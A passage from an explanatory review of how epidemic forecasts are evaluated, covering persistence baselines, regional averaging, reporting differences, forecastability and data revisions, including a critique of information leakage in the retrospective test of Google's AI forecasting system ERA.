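*SPATIALEPIBENCH* (Lyu, Turcan and Wilder, 2026) tests models that forecast each region partly from data on its neighbours, an approach that seems promising because outbreaks spread between places. It compares 11 of these spatiotemporal models with two simpler statistical methods and a persistence baseline, which repeats the last value. The 11 datasets mostly cover COVID-19 in the United States. Every eight days or weeks, depending on the data, the researchers retrained each model on the latest 100 observations and forecast up to four weeks ahead.

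Every method was more accurate than the baseline, which repeats the last value, in fewer than half of its forecasts. This win rate counts every forecast equally, so large regions can't dominate it. Almost all the methods also had a higher RMSE than the baseline. The result was similar during outbreaks, when the baseline should do poorly because cases are rising quickly. The models predicted too few cases in outbreaks and slightly too many at other times.

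Lyu and colleagues then tried adding knowledge about epidemics to the models, such as equations for how infection spreads, or the day of the week. With the best combination for each model and dataset, RMSE fell by 9% on average and some models became more accurate than the baseline, but most were still worse. Zeros and outliers explained part of the gap. Leaving them out reduced many models' errors relative to the baseline by 10 to 25%, and for US COVID-19 cases the best setup was then more accurate than a forecast that repeats the last value at nearly every horizon.

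An AI agent also wrote its own forecasting model, following instructions to use data from neighbouring regions. The model was more accurate than repeating the last observed value on six of the 11 datasets. Removing the parts that used neighbouring regions often improved it further, which suggests that sharing a border is a poor guide to how disease spreads between US states.

These results are a strong reason not to trust a complicated model that nobody has compared with persistence. They don't show that forecasting is hopeless, because a hundred observations are few for training a neural network, the benchmark covers only point forecasts, and the models had no data on travel or other signals of disease.

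*EpiCastBench* seems to contradict this benchmark, because its "Naive" model had the highest median error at every horizon. Its best models were TimesFM and Chronos-2, general-purpose models pretrained on large collections of time series, which Lyu and colleagues didn't test. The two baselines may also have differed. Panja and colleagues describe Naive as relying on the last observation, but in their week-ahead test on Belgian COVID-19 data, it had an RMSE of 291 cases, compared with 4.4 for the best model. In the Czech data, the figures were 217 and 0.9. Repeating the last value could be that far off only if that value was very unusual. Naive more likely did something else, such as forecasting a long-run average, in which case beating it is little evidence that a model would beat persistence.

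### Three ways to average over regions

The choice of average can change which model ranks first, even when every model is scored with the same measure. In an invented example, three models forecast one large region and two small ones. The baseline has a WIS of 100 in the large region and 10 in each small one.

| Model | Large region | Small region 1 | Small region 2 | Mean WIS | Geometric mean of ratios to baseline | Average rank |
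|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metro | 80 | 12 | 12 | 34.7 | 1.05 | 2.33 |
| Even | 95 | 7 | 7 | 36.3 | 0.78 | 2.00 |
| Rural | 150 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 54.3 | 0.86 | 1.67 |

Metro wins if the evaluator adds up errors in cases, Even wins if each region has equal weight, and Rural wins by average rank.

Adding up the absolute errors in case counts across regions gives every misjudged case the same weight. This suits a national agency that sends staff or medicine to the regions, because most of the patients are in large regions. An agency planning a single national stockpile needs only the total, so it should score the forecast of the total instead. If a model is 20 cases too high in one region and 20 too low in another, the regional errors add up to 40, but they cancel out in the national total.

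Weighting regions equally suits state health departments that each run their own response, and modellers who want a method that will work in new places. But small regions have noisier counts, so chance has more influence on the result. Log-scale scores weight regions close to equally, though in the European data they gave slightly more weight to small counts.

Ranks suit an official who needs one dependable forecast and wants to avoid a model that often does badly. They also limit the effect of a broken score, since the MASE of 4,175 in Taiwan counts only as a last place. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* ranked models separately for each of 55 US locations, each week and each horizon. The hub's ensemble was the only model in the top half for more than 75% of its forecasts, but it ranked first less often than any other model. Some individual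 models were often near the top and often near the bottom, because their narrow intervals either contained the outcome or missed it. The full distribution of ranks shows this variation, whereas an average rank would have made these models look mediocre.

*Ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 activity to support Australia's pandemic response* found a similar pattern with log-scale CRPS. The ensemble rarely ranked first but ranked first or second about two-thirds of the time. These rankings cover only days with at least one reported case. Excluding days with zero cases avoids unstable scores, but it could favour models that overpredict, because a forecast of many cases would have been most wrong on those days.

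Ranks don't reflect the size of the errors. Rural has the best average rank because it narrowly beats Even in two small regions, although it does 50% worse than the baseline in the region where most people live. An official who chose it on rank alone would have a worse forecast for most patients.

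## Regions that report differently

Two regions with the same population and the same epidemic can report very different numbers of cases if one tests far more people than the other. Dividing the counts by population doesn't remove the difference, because the populations are equal. *Estimating Epidemic Rate Parameters* (2026) cites an estimate that surveillance recorded 13% of COVID-19 infections up to September 2020. A reporting fraction that differs between regions but stays constant is fairly manageable, but one that changes during the evaluation period can cause a worse model of the epidemic to score better than a more accurate one.

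### A constant reporting fraction

Suppose two regions each have 1,000 true cases a week, and one reports 50% of them while the other reports 5%. Their reported counts follow Poisson distributions with means of 500 and 50. One forecaster predicts these means exactly. Another overestimates the epidemic by 20% in both regions and predicts 600 and 60.

| Forecast | Measure | 50% reported | 5% reported |
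|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly right | MAE | 17.8 | 5.6 |
| Exactly right | RMSE | 22.4 | 7.1 |
| Exactly right | Log-scale error | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| 20% too high | MAE | 100 | 10.5 |
| 20% too high | RMSE | 102.5 | 12.2 |
| 20% too high | Log-scale error | 0.18 | 0.20 |

The second forecaster makes the same mistake about the epidemic in both regions, but her MAE is almost ten times as high in the region with better reporting. Taking logarithms nearly removes this difference, because the reporting fraction multiplies both the forecast and the count and cancels out of their ratio. The noise remains, so the perfect forecaster's log-scale error is about three times as high in the region that reports 5%.

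Low reporting also makes good and bad forecasts harder to tell apart. The second forecaster's RMSE is 4.6 times the first's in the region that reports 50%, but only 1.7 times in the region that reports less. The noise also lowers the correlation, just as it would in a region with a tenth of the population.

Differences in reporting affect a fixed outbreak threshold more severely. If an outbreak means 100 reported cases in a week, the first region reaches that threshold with 200 true cases and the second with 2,000. An epidemic that peaks at 1,500 true cases a week in both regions would count as an outbreak only in the first, and the second would have no outbreak weeks from which to calculate an AUC.

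Setting the threshold from each region's own past counts solves the problem of different reporting rates, because reporting a constant fraction of cases lowers the threshold and the counts by the same proportion. The Moving Epidemic Method, a common way to define the start of an influenza season, sets its threshold this way. *Evaluation of the Automated and Early Detection of Seasonal Epidemic Onset* (Otero, Emborg and colleagues, 2026) compared it with a newer Danish method on 63 surveillance series from 21 European countries.

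### When testing expands

Suppose true incidence stays at 1,000 cases a week while the reporting fraction rises from 10% to 30% over five weeks. The reported counts are 100, 150, 200, 250 and 300, so they triple although the epidemic hasn't grown. After week 2, two forecasters, Steady and Trend, predict the reported counts for the next three weeks. Steady correctly expects infections to stay constant but assumes the region will keep reporting 15% of them. Trend doesn't estimate infections and adds 50 cases a week to the last reported count.

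| Week | 3 | 4 | 5 | MAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported count | 200 | 250 | 300 | |
| Steady | 150 | 150 | 150 | 100 |
| Trend | 200 | 250 | 300 | 0 |

Trend has a perfect score, but a health department that divided Trend's forecasts by the 15% reporting fraction would expect 2,000 infections in week 5, twice the true number. Log-scale scores don't help, because Steady's forecast and the count reflect different reporting fractions. The ranking also depends on when the test ends. If reporting levels off at 30%, the counts stay at 300. Trend then forecasts 350, 400 and 450 for the next three weeks and has an MAE of 100, while Steady forecasts 300 each week and has an MAE of 0.

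Whether the score was unfair to Steady depends on the forecast's purpose. A laboratory manager or the head of a contact-tracing team has to handle the reported cases, whatever caused them to rise. For them, Steady's forecast was wrong because it did not account for the growth in testing. A forecaster who predicted both the stable epidemic and the extra tests would have scored as well as Trend.

An agency deciding whether to close schools needs to know about infections rather than reported cases. Memon and colleagues argue that forecasting alone can't close the gap between the data and the underlying epidemic, and they want models that represent the epidemic separately from how it is observed.

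Forecasts of infections are hard to score because reported counts depend on both the number of infections and the fraction reported. For example, 1,000 infections reported at 10% and 500 reported at 20% both produce 100 reported cases. Scoring forecasts against a model's estimate of infections would favour teams that share that model's assumptions.

*Joint Modeling of Two Stochastic Processes, with Application to Learning Hospitalization Dynamics* (2026) considers a more cautious approach, which treats reported cases as nearly complete when testing is widely available and as only a lower bound on infections at other times. A lower bound can show that a forecast of infections is too low, but not that it is too high. Reported cases are therefore a more practical target for a competition than infections.

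An Australian study shows that the two aims can also be compatible. In *Accounting for Healthcare-Seeking Behaviours and Testing Practices in Real-Time Influenza Forecasts*, Moss, Zarebski and colleagues (2019) used Flutracking, a weekly online survey that asks volunteers whether they have a fever and cough and whether they were tested for influenza. The table compares the survey's results for New South Wales with the reported cases in Sydney, the state capital.

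| | 2016 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Surveys completed per week | 8,439 | 9,405 |
| Participants with flu-like illness per week | 178 | 218 |
| Of these, tested for influenza | 5 | 14 |
| Influenza cases reported in Sydney over the year | 25,613 | 71,752 |

The share of participants who were ill rose only from 2.1% to 2.3%, but the share of ill participants who were tested rose from about 3% to 6%. More testing could therefore explain much of the near-tripling in reported cases. It can't explain everything that happened in Australia that year, because hospital admissions and deaths were also high. The survey estimate is also rough, because it is based on a handful of tests a week.

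Moss and colleagues simulated the epidemic and multiplied the simulated infections by the chance that an infected person would appear in the count. They adjusted this chance each week to match the survey. For the 2014–2016 seasons, the forecasts worked best when they assumed that testing changed 75% more in the general population than among the volunteers. When they applied this adjustment to 2017, forecasts of the reported counts improved greatly in Sydney, Brisbane and Melbourne but got worse in Perth.

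Unlike the other data, the Perth data came only from the public laboratory, and 40 to 60% of the cases were hospital patients, who are likely to be tested however the public behaves. The change in testing barely affected these counts, so correcting for it introduced an error.

The size of the improvement elsewhere is less certain than its direction. For each week, Moss and colleagues divided the probability that the adjusted forecast gave to the later counts by the probability that the unadjusted forecast gave them, and averaged these ratios. A few weeks with large ratios can dominate this average. For example, ratios of 1,000 and 1/1,000 favour opposite forecasts equally strongly, but their average is about 500.

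### Noise and the persistence baseline

Dividing a model's error by that of a persistence baseline seems to adjust for regional differences in the reporting fraction, since the same fraction applies to both forecasts, but not for differences in noise. *A prospective real-time transfer learning approach to estimate influenza hospitalizations* uses this ratio with RMSE for US hospital forecasts. Noise adds to the baseline's error twice, because the baseline repeats the noise in the last count and can't predict the noise in the next one.

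Suppose true incidence and the reporting fraction are constant, so that each reported count is a fixed mean m plus independent noise with variance v.

1. A forecaster who always predicts m misses only by the noise in the new count, so her MSE is v.
2. The persistence baseline misses by the difference between the noise in the new count and the noise in the old one.
3. The two are independent, so their variances add up, and the baseline's MSE is 2v.
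4. The ratio of the RMSEs is √(v / 2v) = 0.71.

The forecaster appears to beat persistence by 29% although there was nothing to predict. If she estimated the mean from the previous ten weeks, the ratio would still be 0.74. CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research centre, describes skill as the gain in accuracy that comes purely from the "smarts" of the forecasting system. Little of the forecaster's gain is skill in this sense, because it comes from forecasting the average.

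Real counts are seldom pure noise, but the same effect appears in a weaker form. If counts vary around a stable mean m with variance s², and the correlation between one week's count and the next is r, then the MSE is s² for a forecast of the mean and 2s²(1 − r) for persistence. The mean is therefore more accurate when r is below 0.5. The best weighted average of the two forecasts is m plus r times the difference between the last count and m. Its MSE is s²(1 − r²), so its RMSE is √((1 + r)/2) times that of persistence.

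This simple rule improves more on persistence where reporting is poor. Suppose the two regions that report 50% and 5% of cases have the same epidemic, with a standard deviation of 200 true cases and a correlation of 0.95 from week to week. Noise reduces that correlation to 0.90 in the first region's counts and 0.63 in the second's. The rule predicts the next count 2% better than persistence in the first region and 10% better in the second. Most of its advantage in the second region comes from not copying the noise in the latest count.

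A stronger baseline removes this advantage. Murphy (1992), in *Climatology, persistence, and their linear combination as standards of reference*, pointed out that meteorologists had known for 30 years that a mixture of the average and the last value predicts better than either alone, but had hardly changed how they measured skill. He expected the skill scores of many weather forecasts to fall if evaluators used the mixture as the baseline. Outbreak forecasters would first need a sensible average, which is difficult to find for a new disease.

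*A real-time forecasting framework for emerging infectious diseases affecting animal populations* compares forecasts of daily horse influenza cases in four Australian outbreak clusters with a baseline that repeats the latest available count. The forecasts beat this baseline at almost all horizons in Hunter Valley, the smallest cluster, which never had more than 17 cases a day. In another cluster, the baseline was better at every horizon beyond the present. Noise may explain the difference, since small daily counts are noisy and this makes the baseline easier to beat, but four clusters are too few to separate noise from other differences between the outbreaks.

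### How regular each state's series is

White and León (2026), in *Forecastability of infectious disease time series*, found that models forecasting US hospital data looked worst, relative to the baseline, where the data were noisiest. The constant-incidence example suggests that they should look best there.

They measured noise with a quantity called forecastability, which Goerg proposed in 2013. Any series can be written as a sum of waves of different frequencies, and its spectral density f(ω) gives the share of the variance at each frequency ω. Forecastability compares how evenly the variance is spread with the most even spread possible:

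Ω = 1 − (−∫ f(ω) ln f(ω) dω) / ln(2π)

The integral runs from −π to π. Pure noise contains all frequencies equally and has a forecastability of 0%, while a single perfect wave has 100%. In a simplified version with eight possible frequencies, a series whose variance is split equally between two of them has a forecastability of 1 − ln 2 / ln 8, or 67%. Multiplying a series by a constant doesn't change its forecastability, so a low reporting fraction affects forecastability only by adding noise.

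White and León calculated forecastability for laboratory-confirmed COVID-19 and influenza admissions in each US state and the whole country, for the seasons 2022–23 and 2023–24. They compared it with the average scores of the two forecast hubs' ensembles and baselines, all on the log scale with 1 added to each number. The next table shows how much each score changed for each 10-percentage-point increase in forecastability. Negative numbers mean better scores in more regular series, and numbers in brackets are not statistically significant at the 5% level.

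| Disease and season | Ensemble MAE | Baseline MAE | Ensemble WIS | Baseline WIS | Ensemble relative WIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, 2022–23 | −0.086 | −0.101 | −0.063 | (−0.006) | −0.115 |
| COVID-19, 2023–24 | −0.046 | −0.059 | −0.042 | −0.037 | −0.049 |
| Influenza, 2022–23 | (−0.064) | (−0.043) | (−0.017) | 0.052 | −0.101 |
| Influenza, 2023–24 | −0.069 | −0.049 | −0.042 | (−0.002) | −0.104 |

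For COVID-19 in 2022–23, forecastability was 10% in Idaho and 30% for the whole country, the lowest and highest values, and the ensemble's WIS was 0.26 in Idaho and 0.14 nationally. The ensemble's lead over the baseline also grew with forecastability for both diseases, in both seasons and at every horizon. This is probably because a good model can follow the rises and falls in a regular series, while a persistence forecast can't. This gain must have outweighed any advantage the ensemble got from noise in the less regular states.

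In White and León's results, the baseline's MAE also improved significantly with forecastability in three of the four cases, and for COVID-19 it improved slightly faster than the ensemble's. The ensemble's growing lead for COVID-19 therefore probably came from better prediction intervals rather than better central forecasts. These results don't fully support White and León's claim that the growing lead was due to the ensemble alone and that the baseline's performance had no such relationship with forecastability.

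Forecastability also rose with population. With daily data, the slope was between 6 and 7 percentage points per 100 million people for both diseases and seasons. (The published table lists these as slopes on the logarithm of population, but their size only makes sense per person.) No state has more than 40 million people, so the national series strongly influences this result. The link with population was much less clear for the percentage of emergency department visits due to each disease. White and León think adding up more patients reduces noise, and that large populations don't necessarily have more predictable epidemics.

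Forecastability depends heavily on how the data are prepared. White and León replaced each daily count with the sum of the last seven days, then took the change from one day to the next. When they kept only one value a week, forecastability fell, and its link with population was significant in just one of four cases. Forecast hubs mostly score weekly counts, so the weekly result is more relevant. In Maryland's influenza data, summing counts over more days raised forecastability for the same epidemic until it levelled off.

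The preparation can make noise look regular. The daily change in a seven-day sum is today's count minus the count a week ago, so each day's noise is added to the series and then subtracted a week later. In theory, this gives pure daily noise a forecastability of about 17% instead of 0%, though an estimate from a single season could differ. Small places had a minimum forecastability of about 10% for both diseases, and at least part of that may come from the preparation.

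A regular season can still be hard to forecast. In 20 years of influenza admissions in California, seasons with higher peaks had higher forecastability (adjusted R² of 0.81), yet forecasts usually do worst during rapid growth and around peaks. White and León calculated forecastability from complete seasons, so it isn't available in advance. They suggest using it afterwards to adjust scores when comparing seasons. The adjustment should use data prepared in the same way everywhere, or a change from daily to weekly reporting would look like a change in how hard the season was to forecast.

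### Countries that count different things

Regions may also define a case differently. Influenza-like illness (ILI) usually requires a fever and a cough or sore throat, while acute respiratory infection (ARI) is broader and includes more patients who don't have influenza. Both are based on symptoms, so they also include illnesses caused by other viruses.

Definitions can also change within a country. *Forecasting Influenza Hospitalizations Using a Bayesian Hierarchical Nonlinear Model with Discrepancy* (2024) notes that before the 2021 season, the US definition of ILI excluded patients whose illness had a known cause other than influenza. Without that exclusion, a patient known to have COVID-19 can count as a case of ILI.

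*Forecasting influenza in Europe using a metapopulation model incorporating cross-border commuting* (Kramer, Pei and Shaman, 2020) combined influenza surveillance data from 12 countries. Some countries reported influenza-like illness (ILI) and others acute respiratory infection (ARI), and France switched from ARI to ILI before the 2014–15 season. To remove other infections, the researchers multiplied each week's cases by the share of influenza tests that were positive. They couldn't calculate rates because countries generally didn't report the total number of patients who visited participating doctors, and figures for the population covered were missing or inconsistent.

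Each country's counts were multiplied by a scaling factor, chosen so that, where possible, between 15% and 50% of the model's population would catch influenza in a season. The scaling makes the counts usable in a model, but it assumes the relative size of epidemics in different countries instead of measuring it.

The scaling factor also affects the scores. Kramer and colleagues defined the start of an outbreak as the first of three consecutive weeks with more than 500 scaled cases. If a country's scaled counts were 300, 600, 900 and 1,200, the outbreak would start in the second week. Doubling the scaling factor would move the start to the first week. In 29 of 198 combinations of country, season and influenza type, no outbreak started by this definition, and the researchers excluded these from the statistical comparison.

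The study's main question was whether a model of all 12 countries, linked by commuters and air passengers, would forecast better than a separate model for each country. There were no statistically significant differences in how well the two approaches forecast the outbreak's start, peak week or peak size, although similar linked models had improved forecasts for US states and the boroughs of New York City.

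Kramer and colleagues think the most likely reason is that the data aren't comparable between countries. A separate model for each country can compensate for a wrong scaling factor, but in a linked model the same error makes the number of infected travellers crossing the border too high or too low. This is plausible, though they didn't test it directly. A simpler explanation they offer is that cross-border commuters are only 0.9% of commuters in Europe, and the model left out other travel by car and train.

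European data are still hard to compare. *Kuramoto Phase Synchronization in Regional Epidemic Dynamics* (2026) started with 28 countries and dropped Germany, Bulgaria and Cyprus because they report only ARI. It dropped another 13 for missing weeks, leaving 12. Some gaps are deliberate, since Italy reports only from October to April. An evaluator who averaged scores over all available weeks would include quiet summers for some countries but only the influenza season for Italy.

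Scoring ILI and ARI as separate targets at least avoids mixing them, and the results can differ between the two. *Chronos-2* scored them separately on forecasts from Europe's RespiCast hub, and its advantage over the hub's ensemble at longer horizons was most marked for ARI.

### More comparable targets

The most direct remedy is to report a denominator along with the cases. If 50 of 1,000 patients have flu-like illness one week and half the clinics fail to report the next, the count may fall to 25 among 500 patients, but the share stays at 5%. For this reason, Kramer and colleagues recommend that countries publish the total number of visits to participating doctors. The share can still mislead when the denominator changes for other reasons. If patients postpone routine visits over Christmas, the share with flu-like illness rises even though no more people are ill.

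The data from Perth suggest that hospital admissions depend less on people's willingness to seek a test, but hospital surveillance also changes. *Respi-Radar*, an evaluation of Belgium's monitoring system, found that the system underestimated admissions for severe respiratory infections in November and December 2023, after the country added hospitals to the network and changed how it collected the data. White and León add that doctors may test less for influenza outside the season, and that tests for several viruses at once can find influenza that nobody was looking for. Admissions are also much rarer than cases, so admission counts are noisier in small regions.

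Wastewater includes virus from people who never see a doctor, but it is also noisy, partly because rain dilutes the samples. *EpiFlow* used samples from 36 treatment plants serving about half of Virginia's population, most of which sampled once a week. The wastewater series was much less predictable than hospital admissions. It usually led admissions by one or two weeks during surges, but at other times the relationship weakened or reversed. Adding wastewater still improved the forecasts. During surges, 66% of admissions fell within the 95% intervals four weeks ahead, compared with 43% for a model using admissions alone. Wastewater is therefore a useful input, but its changing relationship with admissions makes it a poor substitute for them when scoring forecasts.

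Scoring forecasts of the wastewater signal itself creates another problem of scale. Alhassan, Karami and colleagues (2025), in *COVID-19 Forecasting from U.S. Wastewater Surveillance Data*, forecast CDC's viral activity level, which is e raised to the number of standard deviations above a site's baseline. This makes sites with different populations and laboratories easier to combine, but the same level can mean different numbers of infections in two places if one site's readings usually vary more. Which of their 11 models performed best depended on the region and forecast horizon. They used CDC's published regional series and did not model differences in how often sites took samples, so some of the regional differences may come from sampling.

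The true number of infections is known only in a simulation. Béchade, Lundh and Gerlee (2026), in *Evaluation of respiratory disease hospitalisation forecasts using synthetic outbreak data*, simulated 324 outbreaks in a population of one million, combining 81 versions of a disease with four patterns of human movement. They tested 14 models and six ensembles on the exact number of people who needed hospital care each day. An evaluator could extend this by passing one simulated outbreak through several reporting systems, such as one that records a constant 10% of cases and one in which the share recorded rises to 30%. A score suited to infection forecasts should rank the models similarly under both.

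Simulated outbreaks are only as realistic as their assumptions. The individual models did worse on real COVID-19 data than on the simulated outbreaks. Among the ensembles, one that adapted to the current spread of the disease did best on simulated data, but the simple median of the models did best on real data.

When no common target is available, evaluators can compare models within each region and then combine the results, much as Hamill and Juras recommend for places with different climates. Each comparison then uses the same case definition and reporting fraction for every model. This works well for choosing a model, but it can't show whether Germany's forecasts are better than Italy's. It also doesn't protect against a reporting fraction that changes during the evaluation, because Trend would beat Steady in any region where testing was expanding. Evaluators can check for this by plotting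 the number of tests, or the share that are positive, beside the forecast errors. If a model leads only while testing is expanding, it may have predicted the growth in testing rather than the disease.

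## Late, revised and anomalous data

A health department forecasting next week's hospital admissions has only the counts published so far, and the newest of these are usually the least complete. A researcher who tests a model a year later can download corrected counts for every week. If her model uses them, comparing its forecasts with those other teams made at the time is unfair, even if she scores them all against the same outcomes. In a prominent test of an AI system, this difference in data probably produced most of the system's apparent lead over the official US forecast.

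### Two choices of data version

Evaluators choose a data version twice, once for the counts given to the model and once for the counts used to score its forecasts. For example, a group of hospitals might publish an initial admissions count at the end of each week and correct it as late reports arrive.

| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First figure | 80 | 90 | 110 | 112 | 128 |
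| Figure on record at the end of week 4 | 100 | 120 | 130 | 112 | |
| Final figure | 100 | 120 | 135 | 140 | 160 |

A persistence forecast for week 5 made at the end of week 4 would have been 112, but the same forecast run a year later on the revised data would be 140.

| Data given to the model | Forecast for week 5 | Error against the first figure (128) | Error against the final figure (160) |
|---|---|---|---|
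| On record at the end of week 4 | 112 | 16 | 48 |
| Final | 140 | 12 | 20 |

The same method's error against the final figure is 58% smaller when it starts from final data than when it starts from the data available on the forecast date. Testing a model with information nobody had on the forecast date is called information leakage. A researcher who compared her retrospective forecast with a rival's archived one could report a large improvement even if both had only repeated the last count.

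Forecasts can be scored sooner against the first reported figures, but this rewards teams for predicting how incomplete the first report will be. A forecaster who correctly expected 160 admissions would be scored as 32 too high. Hospitals have to treat all 160 patients, so scoring against the final figure is more useful to them.

Reported figures take time to settle. If an evaluator scores a whole season on one day, the early weeks will have had months of corrections and the last weeks only a few days. Scoring each week after the same delay avoids this, but the delay has to suit the country, since figures settle much faster in some countries than in others. Giving one model better inputs than its rivals damages a comparison more than a poor choice of scoring version, which affects every team's target in the same way.

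### An AI system tested on final data

*An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature* in 2026) describes Google's Empirical Research Assistance (ERA). A language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score, and a search procedure decides which earlier version to develop next. One of the paper's six scientific tasks was to forecast weekly COVID-19 admissions in 52 US states and territories for the current week and the next three, scored by WIS. The main comparison was with the ensemble of CDC's COVID-19 forecast hub.

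The retrospective test covered the 2024–25 season. ERA ran a new 2,000-step search for every two weeks of the season. It selected the program that had forecast best over six weeks and used it for the following three. The resulting forecasts, called Google Retrospective, had a mean WIS of 25.9, 11% lower than the ensemble's 29.1.

The ensemble combined forecasts that teams submitted during the season, based on the counts available each week. ERA used the data as they stood on May 1, 2025, for the entire season. Aygün and colleagues disclosed this in their methods and noted that it ignored possible differences between the May data and the data available on each forecast date.

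Final data could help ERA in two ways. Its programs started each forecast from a corrected count, and the search compared candidate programs on corrected counts. The search could therefore favour a program that relies entirely on the latest count. Such a program works well on final data but badly in a week when a third of the reports are late.

The test dates suggest another possible leak. According to *Peer Review File*, the referees' reports and replies that *Nature* published with the paper, ERA chose its program for April 5, 12 and 19 by testing candidates on forecasts dated February 22 to March 29. Each set of forecasts covered four weeks, so those dated March 29 extended to at least April 19. If ERA scored all four weeks, it chose the program partly from April counts that were not yet available on April 5.

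One referee asked to see the forecasts plotted against the counts, because a model can score well in quiet periods just by predicting a low, constant number with narrow intervals. Aygün and colleagues added plots and concluded that the improvement was real across different places and phases of the epidemic.

Bracher and Funk noticed another problem partly from plots of this kind in the published supplement. The ensemble's forecasts often did not line up with the counts just before them, especially in Washington, DC, and Puerto Rico. Later revisions to the data can cause such a mismatch. If a forecast starts from 60 but the plot shows a count of 100, 60 may have been the figure on record when the forecast was made.

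### Sorting the forecasts by revision

To test their suspicion, Bracher and Funk obtained the forecasts from Aygün's team and checked how much the latest available count was later revised in each of 1,430 cases. A case is one state or territory on one forecast date, with scores averaged over the four weeks ahead. They divided Google Retrospective's mean WIS by the ensemble's within each group, so a ratio below 1 favours Google.

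| Later change in the latest count | Share of cases | Relative WIS in this group | Relative WIS in this group and those above |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 1% | 20% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1–5% | 21% | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| 5–10% | 20% | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| 10–25% | 22% | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| More than 25% | 18% | 0.69 | 0.89 |

The two forecasts were equally good where the latest count hardly changed, but Google's was 31% better where the count changed by more than a quarter. Grouping by the change in number of admissions gave a similar result, with a relative WIS of 1.01 for changes of at most one admission and 0.81 for changes of more than 25.

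Nine of the 1,430 cases, those with the biggest changes in admissions, accounted for 20% of Google Retrospective's total lead over the ensemble. In those nine, the ensemble's mean WIS was 189 and Google Retrospective's was 88, an average difference of 101 points per case, or 909 in total. Over all 1,430 cases, the average lead was 3.2 points, or 4,576 in total. Leaving out the nine cases would reduce Google's lead from 11% to about 9%.

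The forecasts dated December 28, 2024, contributed 28% of the gain. Google's mean WIS that week was 49, compared with 73 for the ensemble. Holidays often delay reports, so a model with final data has an unusually large advantage at that time of year.

Revisions to US hospital data are often small. In the 2022–23 influenza season, 83% of updates to a state or territory's weekly count changed it by fewer than 10 admissions. But a few large revisions can still determine which forecasts have the better average WIS.

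Bracher and Funk conclude that leakage explains virtually all of the gain. Their table is strong evidence that leakage explains much of it, but doesn't quite prove their full conclusion. Google still led by 7% after they left out cases where the latest count changed by more than 25%. Part of that lead may also come from leakage, because earlier counts may have changed in the remaining cases.

Large revisions may also occur in weeks that are hard to forecast for other reasons, such as a sudden surge over Christmas, and a better model could have a real advantage in those weeks. Running ERA's programs on the archived versions of the data would separate the two explanations more directly than sorting finished forecasts. Ideally, the search that produced the programs would also be rerun on archived data, because the original search used corrected counts.

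Matching the ensemble where there was little to leak is still a good result for machine-written software, because ensembles are hard to beat and ERA had only past admissions and population figures.

### The real-time test

Martinson, Brenner and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective multi-pathogen disease forecasting using autonomous LLM-guided tree search*, tested a revised system on influenza, COVID-19 and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV) during the 2025–26 US season. They submitted forecasts before the counts existed, so later revisions could not leak into the forecasts. The system's ensemble consistently matched or outperformed the CDC hubs' ensembles, and Bracher and Funk report that it topped the leader boards for all three diseases.

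CDC has since published its own influenza evaluation, *FluSight 2025-2026 Evaluation* (2026), which included 39 of the 53 submitted models. To be included, a model had to submit at least 75% of the forecasts, among other conditions. The official ensemble ranked seventh. Shamsi (2026), in *Google's AI ranks #1 for predicting flu hospitalizations*, reports that Google's model came first.

This success doesn't contradict the criticism of the earlier test. Bracher and Funk showed that the 2024–25 comparison was unfair, not that the system could never beat the ensemble. By the next season, the system combined several machine-written models instead of selecting one, and combining models usually makes forecasts more reliable. According to *Peer Review File*, Google also stopped searching for new code every two weeks and looked for one program per disease that would work throughout the season.

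Rankings also change from season to season. *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* found that performance varied by season and that no type of model was consistently best. In an extreme example, the influenza model in *Generative diffusion models for spatiotemporal influenza forecasting* (2026) ranked 24th of 27 by mean WIS in 2023–24 and first of 36 in 2024–25. Its developers improved it between the two seasons, so differences between the seasons explain only part of the change.

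That model's mean WIS was 61.9 when it ranked 24th and 97.9 when it ranked first. A severe season can raise every model's mean WIS. The model ranked only 11th by relative WIS in the year it ranked first by mean WIS. Anyone claiming to have the best model therefore needs to state the season and the score used.

Even within one season, a short test can give a different result from a long one. For the three forecast dates in April 2025, the hub's ensemble beat Google Retrospective, although the ensemble had poorer data. In the same three weeks, 14 other strategies that ERA had written or combined beat the ensemble, and the paper's abstract features that result. Like Google Retrospective, those strategies had final data, and three weeks is a very short period for comparing so many candidates.

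The real-time results are therefore much better evidence of what the system can do than the retrospective ones, but they cover only one season. CDC notes that forecasts generally became less accurate when influenza was changing quickly, and its ensemble's 95% intervals missed both the sharp rise in late December 2025 and the fall in mid-January. Another season with a different course would test whether Google's lead lasts.

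### When every model gets final data

When a retrospective test compares a new model with forecasts from a hub's archive, as in the ERA study, only the new model has had the corrected counts. A modeller therefore cannot defend the test by arguing that final data help all models alike.

Comparing models on final data is easier to justify when one researcher runs them all on the same data, because no model then has access to more information than another. But some models benefit more from clean data than others, so the ranking may not hold in real-time use.

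Suppose two models in the hospital example forecast week 5, for which the final count is 160. One repeats the latest count, and the other repeats the previous week's count because its designer distrusts first reports.

| Data given to both models | Repeat the latest count | Repeat the previous week's count |
|---|---|---|
| Final | 140, error 20 | 135, error 25 |
| On record at the end of week 4 | 112, error 48 | 130, error 30 |

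Repeating the latest count is more accurate than the cautious model when both use final data, but the cautious model is clearly more accurate when both use the data available at the time of the forecast. An agency that chose its model from the final-data results would choose the wrong one for everyday use, even though the researcher treated both models equally.

A test on final data can still answer a narrower question, such as which model better describes how an epidemic spreads. It is also suitable for evaluating real-time forecasts if revisions are negligible. To check this, researchers should compare the archived counts with the final ones, separately for holidays and for small regions, where a few late reports can make a large relative difference.

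Bracher and Funk argue that new methods should preferably compete in the hubs in real time. Where that isn't possible, researchers should reconstruct the data as they stood on each forecast date, and archives exist for this purpose. Real-time tests are slower, since a team has to wait months for one season's results, whereas a retrospective test can cover several past seasons at once. Archived data make the retrospective test much fairer, but hindsight can still influence a model's design. For example, a designer who knows that a season had two peaks may build a model that predicts two.

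### Estimating counts that are still incomplete

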